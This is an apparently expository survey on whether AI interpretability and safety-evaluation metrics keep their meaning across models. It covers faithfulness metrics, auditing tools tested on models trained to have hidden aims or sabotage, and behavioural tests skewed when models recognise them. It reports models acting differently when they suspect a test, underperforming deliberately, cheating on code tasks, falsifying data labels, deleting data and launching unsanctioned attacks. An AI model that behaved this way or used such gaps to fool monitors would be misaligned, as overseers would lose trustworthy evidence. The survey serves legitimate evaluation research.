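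The metrics in the table measure changes in the probability of the answer. The original versions, which record only whether the answer changes, did far worse. In Qwen, the original version of the metric that cuts the reasoning short scored the faithful explanation higher 3% of the time, compared with 75% for the probability version. A yes-or-no metric usually gives both explanations the same score, and Zaman and Srivastava count ties as failures, so the low figure does not mean that the unfaithful explanation scored higher.

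*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) cites another test against ground truth, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

In 2025, Tutek and colleagues proposed testing faithfulness by changing the model's weights instead of the text of its reasoning. They fine-tune the model to make one step of its reasoning less probable, then ask the question again without a chain of thought. They repeat this for every step, with five rounds of fine-tuning per step. If the answer changes at any point, they count the reasoning as faithful, because the model apparently needed the knowledge in that step.

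Fine-tuning can also change an answer by accident. With five steps there are 25 altered models, and if each had an independent 1% chance of an accidental change, at least one would change its answer on 22% of questions.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with control tasks in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. These tasks serve the same purpose as the random networks used to test sparse autoencoder scores. They made Llama 3 models unlearn either an irrelevant sentence about as long as the original step or the step itself with its words shuffled. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer changed, averaged over four datasets.

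| What the model unlearned | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning step | 67.6% | 36.3% | 22.8% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 45.6% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| The step with its words shuffled | 51.0% | 24.7% | 20.4% |

The score falls by 45 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, but the irrelevant-sentence control falls too, by 25 points. More than half of the apparent decline in faithfulness therefore comes from a drop in the baseline that the control measures. At 70 billion parameters, the reasoning step matters barely more than an irrelevant sentence, and on one dataset it matters less.

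This does not show that the 70-billion-parameter model's reasoning is unfaithful. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more alternative routes to an answer, so removing one piece of knowledge has little effect. They also used the 8-billion-parameter model's learning rates on the largest model, which may have made the unlearning less effective. Either effect would lower the score's loading even if faithfulness did not change.

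### Whether gains carry over

If these metrics measured the same construct, training a model to do better on one should usually improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026). They sampled several chains of thought for each question, trained the model towards those that one metric rated most faithful, and measured how the other metrics changed.

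Four of the metrics, shown in the first four rows of the fact-checking table, alter the written reasoning. Training on one of the four improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, compared with about 36 expected by chance. Gains carried over more often between these metrics and the unlearning score. Training on one of the four improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on the unlearning score improved another metric in 47 of 55 cases, including some for CC-SHAP.

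Sun and colleagues conclude that the text-based metrics measure related but distinct properties, and recommend the unlearning score as the more reliable training target. But they used that score without subtracting a control such as the irrelevant sentence. Training could therefore have raised the score partly by making the models' answers easier to disturb, rather than by making their reasoning more faithful.

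## Detection methods tested on models trained to have a known flaw

Zaman and Srivastava could test faithfulness metrics because they had given each copy of a model a known false belief. Auditing researchers plant larger flaws in capable models, such as a bias or a hidden aim, and score an auditing tool by whether it reveals them. For example, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three families of secret-keeping models, including one in which the model gives hints about a word it must not say. These tests start with a realistic base model but plant the trait through unrealistically brief and narrow training.

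*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of such models at realistic scale. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 traits, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each trait in two ways. *Transcript distillation* trains the model on conversations in which an assistant shows the trait, and *synthetic document fine-tuning* trains it on documents that describe a model with the trait. Many of the models disclosed their trait when asked, so the team also trained them not to, using two methods.

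An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questions each model, usually with one extra tool, and makes ten guesses about the trait. The audit succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess is right. The construct is the presence of the trait, and the metric is the share of audits that succeed.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the planting itself can give the trait away. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At the middle layer, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's for each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over the passages:

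$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the passage and $j$ the token's position. If fine-tuning changed the model only where the trait is relevant, these averages should be close to zero. To see what the averages contained, Minder and colleagues used Patchscope, which translates a vector into the tokens most associated with it. They also *steered* the fine-tuned model by adding the vector to its activations while it generated text. One model had been fine-tuned to express a love of cats. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began with "a cozy cat coffee".

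The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty held false beliefs, such as wrong facts about baking cakes, six had learned to give bad advice on one subject, six played a game with a secret word, and one preferred cats. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, averaged by base model and type of trait.

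An agent based on GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it had these results and could ask five questions. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even when it could ask fifty questions. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on 30% of the models with the results and on 1% without them.

The traces seem specific to narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, and weaker traces in models adapted to a whole field. They attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. When they replaced the part of the activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's values, three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

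Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data reduced the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. In the smallest Llama model, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, which may explain part of the drop there. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models might not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the trait.

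### Separating the trait from the trace

A tool's score may depend on both the trait and the trace, which adds a term to the linear model:

$$x = \nu + \lambda\,\xi + \gamma\,t + \varepsilon$$

Models trained to have a known flaw usually contain both the flaw and a trace of the fine-tuning that produced it. Calibrating a detection method on these models therefore estimates the combined effect of both on the method's output. If a flaw that arose in ordinary training leaves no such trace, only the flaw itself affects the output.

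Suppose a tool reports a flaw in 10% of models that have neither the trait nor the trace left by training it in. The trait raises that rate by 10 percentage points and the trace raises it by 70, so the tool detects 90% of planted flaws but only 20% of natural ones. An auditor who thinks a model has a 50% chance of being flawed runs the tool and finds nothing. Using the detection rate for planted flaws, the auditor would lower that chance to 10%. The correct figure for a natural flaw is $0.8/(0.8+0.9)$, or 47%, barely below the original 50%.

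Testing the tool on the original model would not reveal this problem, because the original has neither the trait nor a trace of training text about it. Researchers need models that have only one of the two. The cat-loving model comes close to having only the trait, because its training data consisted entirely of number sequences. The cat-related content in its activations can't have come from training text about cats, so the tool must have detected the preference itself. But narrow training may still have made that preference unusually prominent.

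Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, call this prominence *salience*. Slocum noticed that models with planted false facts mentioned those facts in loosely related situations, which made auditing too easy. Cloud and Slocum add that the loss in narrow training doesn't cover most of a model's behaviour, so odd side effects can go uncorrected. They also suspect that what the model learns this way is more fragile.

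### The same trait, planted differently

AuditBench's scores varied with how the traits were planted. On average across tools, the agent found 51.3% of the traits in the easiest group of models, which learned them from documents and had the weaker training against confessing them. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read or change activations raised success in the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference in the group that learned from conversations and had the weaker training, and they slightly lowered success in both groups with the stronger training.

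Some of this gap could be due to differences in trait strength, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not equalize across groups. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for trait strength in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless traits in two models with about 1 billion parameters: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each trait, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training until the trait appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Almost all versions showed the trait at a rate within 6 percentage points of the reference version's.

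This is close to a direct test of Meredith's condition, because the models have the same trait but acquired it in different ways, and the condition failed. One tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using its answers, an investigator identified the trait in 41.1% of cases on average across the trained models. The average was only 10.8% for the most realistic training method, which worked the trait into the developer's own post-training data. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the scores much less than changing the method did, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the difference.

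No simple correction would fix this, because the methods' ranking by readability changed with the trait, the tool and the base model. Even mixing in ordinary data had inconsistent effects. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable drop. They kept the amount of trait data fixed, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the trait fixed, which may explain part of the disagreement.

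The match between versions is imperfect because how often a trait appears is only one aspect of its strength. Two models that mention submarines equally often may differ in how insistently they do it.

Fine-tuning can also do damage that makes a trait harder to detect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared models with planted traits to their base models on general knowledge, chat quality, and how natural their reasoning and activations look. They also tested the logit lens, which decodes intermediate activations into tokens, on 19 of the 1-billion-parameter models from Szablewski and colleagues. The lens revealed more about the trait in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). The 19 models cover only three traits, so they are not independent cases.

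Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' gender, age or race in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Models with a race bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their chat quality. It is therefore hard to predict whether a given tool will look better or worse when tested on a more realistic model with a planted flaw.

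### From a tool's output to an auditor's conclusion

An auditor can also question the model and may learn the answer that way, which can make a detection tool seem more helpful than it was. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the *elicitation confounder*. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as approving a request if oversight is low and logging is off. Some copies learned to explain the true rule, some learned to give a false one, and some gave no explanation. An agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

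When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool that looks inside the model. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each input, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods' outputs mostly reflected each input field's identity and value, not whether the decision depended on that field.

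A tool can also produce good evidence that the auditor fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Their agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits without any extra tool. Letting the agent have the audited model continue raw text, without the usual chat format, made no difference, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used the tool. Success rose to 58.0% when a second language model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

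Some tools lowered the agent's success rate. Steering the model towards honesty reduced it to 22.3%, partly because steered models confessed to flaws they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. In another case, the model had been trained to cheat on impossible programming problems. Sparse autoencoder latents pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

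The success rate therefore measures the tool and the auditor together. A stronger auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5 might ignore false leads and make better use of the latents, which would change the scores, and perhaps the ranking of the tools, even if the tools revealed the same information. A tool can also raise the success rate. In one model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the trait in 1 of 16 runs alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

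### Traits that were there before

A tool that compares a model with an earlier version needs a version without the flaw, which may not exist if the flaw arose in ordinary training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for a tool that makes a model describe its own traits. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, across hundreds of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known trait, until each copy described its trait when asked. With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time, about as often as with Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool.

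Shenoy and colleagues normally train the adapter on an original model that lacks the trait under investigation. For two AuditBench traits, they instead trained a new adapter on a model that already had the trait, without teaching the adapter to report it. The model then described its trait in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the trait was added after the adapter was trained. The rate without an adapter was zero, so the adapter's effect fell by more than half even though the model had the same trait. The comparison covers only two traits, but it isolates one difference between natural and planted flaws, which is that a natural flaw would already be in the model when the adapter is trained.

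The adapter also produces false positives, especially on the original model, whose answers often describe traits from the adapter's training set that the model does not have. On two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of answers described such behaviour, compared with 15.8% on similar models without that trait.

### Flaws that no researcher planted

Some Chinese developers train their models to censor political topics, which gives researchers a known flaw that they did not have to create. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 90 test questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, with more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer might contain. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge. Most of the tests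 used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters.

Some methods that work on models with planted flaws also worked here, including writing the start of the model's answer and fine-tuning the model on unrelated examples of honesty. After this fine-tuning, ten answers per question from the smaller model revealed 73% of the facts, up from 26%. Other methods did not transfer. Having the model write the user's next message had exposed planted secrets, and a version of this method was among the three best tools on AuditBench, but it produced less honest output from the Qwen3 models than ordinary questioning did. Sparse autoencoders had helped uncover planted aims in earlier studies, but Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that they were effective here.

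The tasks differ, because an AuditBench agent must discover an unknown trait, while Casademunt and colleagues knew which facts they were looking for. Censorship is also deliberate, like a planted flaw, and its training data may be similarly narrow. Still, a ranking of tools based only on models with planted flaws would have been misleading for the censored models. Two methods that need no access to activations also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The tools that read activations remain untested on those larger models.

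Anthropic has applied one such tool to an accidental flaw in a frontier model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, investigated this with two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The descriptions suggested that Claude gave too much weight to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language.

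The faulty data is strong evidence, because the researchers could inspect it without relying on the tool. But they already knew about the language switching, so the case tests whether the tool can help explain a flaw, not detect one. The descriptions also sometimes include false details about the text. One success can't establish a success rate, because nobody knows how many other flaws the tool missed.

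### The case for planting traits

Nobody has a complete list of a frontier model's flaws, so researchers can count the flaws a tool misses only when they have planted them. They can also test the tool on models without the planted flaw to measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two benign ones. A human working with an automated agent caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The sample is small, so even an audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would catch all three about 5% of the time.

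Cloud and Slocum add that narrow training can be realistic. Some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, and the later stages of a frontier model's training are probably much narrower than the first. A future model's harmful aims might also be salient in unrelated contexts, as planted aims are.

Zhong and colleagues defend testing tools on models with planted traits by arguing that a tool that fails in an easy setting will probably fail in a hard one. Researchers make the same argument for compiled models. The argument assumes that planting a trait never makes it harder to find, but Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. When they retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most where the models' general abilities had recovered most. Some of its earlier failure may therefore have come from damage done by the original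 training.

Better planting can reduce the damage. Wang and colleagues average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

In a model with an age bias, setting $q$ to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before and moved the model's other behaviour closer to the original model's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to count as planted. They also advise against mixing in chat data without another reason to do so, because it made the models' written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Minder and colleagues' advice to mix in unrelated data may therefore fix one artefact but introduce this new one.

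Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models whose flaws were planted in many different ways, since nobody knows which way produces models most like future frontier models. The range of scores gives a rough idea of how far off the calibration might be, provided that scores on natural flaws fall within that range, which they may not. Even the most realistic method Szablewski and colleagues used changed only one late stage of training, and they expect traits from earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

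## Behavioural tests given to models that recognise a test

Just as the trace of narrow training can raise an auditing tool's score, a model's suspicion that it is in a test can change its score on a behavioural test, which puts the model in a scenario and counts how often it misbehaves. Let $\xi$ be the model's disposition to misbehave and $r$ the share of runs in which it recognises the test. The expected score is then

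$$x = \nu + \lambda\,\xi + \delta\,r$$

where $\delta$ is the effect of recognition. If small models never recognise a test, $r$ is zero for all of them and $\delta r$ is zero whatever $\delta$ is. Their scores then can't reveal $\delta$, however many small models the researchers test. If they all recognise tests equally often, $\delta r$ simply becomes part of the intercept.

If a model misbehaves in 8% of runs where it takes the scenario to be real and in 1% of those where it suspects a test, $\delta$ is −7 percentage points.

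| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Measured rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 60% | $0.4\times8\% + 0.6\times1\% = 3.8\%$ |
| 90% | $0.1\times8\% + 0.9\times1\% = 1.7\%$ |

A developer whose successive models had these three rates would report that misbehaviour had fallen by almost four fifths, although the models' disposition to misbehave had not changed. Another model might also score 1.7% but recognise only 60% of the tests. If it also misbehaves in 1% of the tests it recognises, it misbehaves in just 2.75% of those it takes as real.

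The effect can differ between models. A model that never misbehaves can't score any lower when it recognises a test. If recognition instead cuts each model's misbehaviour rate to an eighth, a model that misbehaves at a rate $p$ in scenarios it takes as real and recognises a fraction $r$ of tests has an expected score of $p(1-\tfrac{7}{8}r)$. Recognition then lowers the loading, so at 90% recognition a difference of 1 percentage point in $p$ changes the expected score by only 0.21 points.

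### Questionnaire answers that become more flattering

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) provide an early example in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models 100 Big Five personality questions in batches of up to 20, starting a new session for each batch. A personality test is much easier to recognise from twenty questions than from one. As the batches grew from one question to twenty, GPT-4's scores on the four traits that people consider desirable rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and its neuroticism score fell by 0.85 points.

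The shift was larger in more recent or more capable models. The table compares batches of one and ten questions, in units of the standard deviation among people.

| Developer | Earlier or smaller model | Later or larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 0.48 | GPT-4: 1.06 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 0.29 | Claude 3 Opus: 0.62 |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B: 0.18 | Llama 3 70B: 0.98 |

The two Llama models have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them. Recognition may explain part of the overall pattern. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Claude 3 recognised the survey about as well as GPT-4 but shifted its answers much less. The effect of recognition therefore seems to differ between models, so an estimate of the effect in one model may not correct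 another model's score.

A longer batch also lets a model's earlier answers influence its later ones. To separate this effect from recognition, Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that a single question came from a Big Five survey. This shifted its answers about as much as a batch of five questions did. Reversing the wording of every item roughly halved the shift, so a general tendency to agree may account for some of it.

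*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a later remedy, in which the model compares two statements that are about equally desirable, so neither answer is much more flattering. Even without the remedy, a model that describes itself differently may not behave differently, since Contreras found self-description and behaviour almost unrelated.

### Recognition and model size

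Small models show some signs of distinguishing tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that suggested either ordinary use or a test. The models' internal distinction between the two became stronger with size, following a power law across four model families. The paper proposes using this relation to forecast recognition in larger models. This forecast would supply $r$ but not $\delta$, and a power law can't hold indefinitely for a share, which can't exceed 100%.

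The cues that models use to recognise a test may also change with model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six models, from Gemma 3 1B to Phi-3 Medium. The smaller ones reacted to the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about its content. Removing the multiple-choice format from a test might therefore stop a small model from recognising it but have little effect on a large one.

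It is difficult to measure whether a model recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested a probe in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the probe separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) raises a related concern, that a model may merely be familiar with the benchmark from its training data.

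The second measure was whether the model wrote that it might be in a test. A judging model found no sign of this in at least 93.9% of the responses from each model. The two measures were almost unrelated across prompts. Their rank correlations were below 0.19 and mostly no better than those for a random direction. A researcher who relies only on what models write may miss cases that a probe would flag, although nobody knows which measure is closer to the recognition that affects behaviour.

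The largest model, Nemotron3-49B, showed written recognition of a test least often, in 0.17% of responses, so written recognition did not simply rise with size. Training can also change the rate while size stays constant. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, it rose from 0.5% after pretraining to 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

### What developers report about frontier models

The system cards that developers publish with new models, which describe their safety tests, now include how often a model writes that it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. OpenAI cut each conversation off at a certain point and had both models write the next turn, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses.

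Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

That comparison excludes recognition only when the model writes it down. If both models were equally disposed to misbehave and recognition explained the whole drop from 73 flags to 34, Astra would have to recognise at least $1-34/73 = 53\%$ of the tasks, even if it never misbehaved in those. That would require a lot of unwritten recognition. OpenAI also showed Sol pairs of real and simulated runs and asked it to pick the real one. Sol chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart, so the simulation was fairly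 realistic, at least to Sol. Astra may notice cues that Sol misses, but a real improvement seems the likelier explanation for much of the drop on these tasks.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of these mentions and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

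Written recognition at those rates could not by itself explain the fall in falsified labels. Halving a rate of 36% gives 18%, but Astra's rate was 0.17%. If its disposition were unchanged, Astra would have to have recognised the test in about 99.5% of the runs in that task and falsified no labels in them. This is possible if almost all its recognition was unwritten, and Apollo's figures can't rule it out. They also don't show how often Astra recognised this particular task as a test, because the recognition rates cover all six test environments.

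Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

The trend continued with OpenAI's next release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but had similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore reads similar scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. The invented example shows how similar scores could hide such a change. If a model scores 1.7% at 60% recognition and its successor scores 1.7% at 90%, the rate in scenarios the model takes as real has risen from 2.75% to 8%. For the GPT-6 models, however, the size of $\delta$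 is unknown, so the similar scores could also reflect an unchanged disposition.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may remark that a task looks like a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI's card therefore distinguishes *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from *oversight gaming*, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

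In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced very hard hacking problems, with an easier target nearby that they were not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on this target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra's metagaming in this test seems to have been mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible. A model can wonder about that without suspecting that the easier target is bait, and only the suspicion of bait gives it an obvious reason to leave the target alone.

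OpenAI identifies oversight gaming by having another language model interpret the written reasoning, and acknowledges in its card that this judgement is not causal. In a separate article, OpenAI says that such reasoning may not remain legible as training continues.

Experiments that alter a model's recognition of a test give better evidence. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its internal representation of being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then wrote much less often that it was being tested, and that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Yet the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement over them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, reports that another model covertly misbehaved more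 often when Apollo removed the parts of its reasoning that mentioned an evaluation.

Recognition could also make misbehaviour more frequent. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which a language model simulated an entire hacking exercise. Astra attacked outside software projects more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's system card reports such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

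Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be harmed, $\delta$ is positive and the test overstates the danger in real use. AISI does not yet know how much this belief influenced the attacks. But in earlier real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. A model can therefore "recognise" a test where there is none. As an estimate of behaviour in real use, the score is off by

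$$\delta\,(r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}})$$

and the error disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings.

### Correcting for recognition

The most direct correction is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic tried this with Petri, a tool in which one language model plays out scenarios to test another. Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios and added a classifier that checks for realism. Across ten target models, both changes lowered the rate at which models recognised the test. But rewriting a scenario can also change the incentive to misbehave, so if misbehaviour rises afterwards, lower recognition may not be the cause.

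Steering doesn't change the test scenario, but it can damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering at some layers made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. Weaker damage might also change how a model behaves, and a researcher could mistake this change for the effect of stopping the model from recognising the test.

Singh and Chaudhary combined cleaning up the prompt with steering against the internal representation of a test. On 200 prompts that the models strongly associated with evaluation, this changed their behaviour in 70.58% of cases on average, more than either method alone. The effect is large, but a changed response is not necessarily the one the model would give in real use.

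Needham and colleagues (2025) suggest reporting evaluation awareness as a separate metric. A researcher who measured both recognition and misbehaviour at two levels of realism could then estimate the misbehaviour rate without recognition. In the invented example, the measured misbehaviour rate is 3.8% at 60% recognition and 1.7% at 90%. A straight line through these points reaches 8% at zero recognition, which is the correct rate.

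Unwritten recognition can make this estimate wrong, depending on how it varies between versions of the test. If the model writes down its recognition in half of the runs where it recognises the test, the researcher sees written recognition rates of 30% and 45%, and the line still reaches 8% at zero. But if the model recognises the test without writing so in 30% of all runs in both versions, the researcher sees 30% and 60%. The line then reaches only 5.9% at zero, because that point still includes the runs with unwritten recognition.

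## Study designs that could detect a change of meaning

One general method is to change something by a known amount and see how the score responds, as researchers do when they measure misbehaviour at two levels of realism. They could use the same method to test whether a calibration from toy models still holds in a large one.

### From one model to another

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways components of two models may correspond. They may do the same job (functional), emerge at the same point in training (developmental), be at a similar depth (positional), interact with other components in similar ways (relational), or occupy a similar region of weight space (configurational). A finding may generalize in one of these ways but not another.

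Trott examined when and where "1-back" attention heads, which attend to the preceding token, form during training. He used nine training runs of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged after about 2 billion tokens at every size, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the preceding token. Their depth was much less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run.

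The heads in larger models also reached higher peak attention. A researcher who counted every head above a fixed cutoff could therefore find more of them in large models. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so heads with a higher peak may not contribute more.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to name their *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question. They distinguish three kinds of question, each needing stronger evidence than the last. For refusals, a researcher might ask whether some activations correlate with refusing, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, or whether a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal if the activations had been different. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50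 papers, about half could be read as answering a harder kind of question than the evidence supported. Calibration on toy models does not fix this mismatch, because a probe that works perfectly on compiled models still shows only that information is present.

Joshi and colleagues also recommend the theory of *transportability*, which gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one setting holds in another. They apply it mainly to new prompts and data, not to larger models. To use it, researchers must state which parts of the system stay the same between settings. For a toy calibration, those parts would have to include the intercept and the loading, but whether these stay the same is unknown.

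### Rules for declaring a metric invariant

Mechanistic Validity, a framework for judging claims about circuits, offers more concrete rules. Its *F07 — Measurement Invariance* describes the configural, metric and scalar levels of invariance, but in practice it tests whether a score ranks circuits in the same order across tasks, prompts or models. Under its rules, a rank correlation above 0.9 counts as strong invariance and makes comparisons between groups valid, while one below 0.7 indicates that the metric's meaning changes with context.

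Neither conclusion follows. A rank correlation does not depend on intercepts, or on loadings as long as they stay positive. In the earlier worked example, both changed between toy and large models but the order stayed the same, so the rank correlation would be 1 even though equal scores corresponded to different levels. With few circuits, a high correlation may also be due to chance. An uninformative score would put three circuits in the same order in both settings one time in six.

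The correlation can be low because the circuits really differ. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found one circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and medium, and another in Pythia models. A good metric should rank candidate circuits differently in the two families, but under the rule we would reject it for doing so.

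Under a further rule in Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance*, researchers compare a metric's average scores on different prompt templates using a Welch ANOVA, a significance test for differences between averages. The metric passes if p is above 0.05. This treats a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none, so when templates do differ, a metric is more likely to pass in a smaller study. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and two templates truly differ by 0.05, the metric will still pass about 80% of the time with ten prompts per template. With 1,000 prompts per template, a trivial difference of 0.01 would make it fail about 60% of the time.

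An equivalence test avoids this. Researchers decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, such as 0.05, and the metric passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. If the templates really are equal, about 70 prompts per template give an 80% chance of passing.

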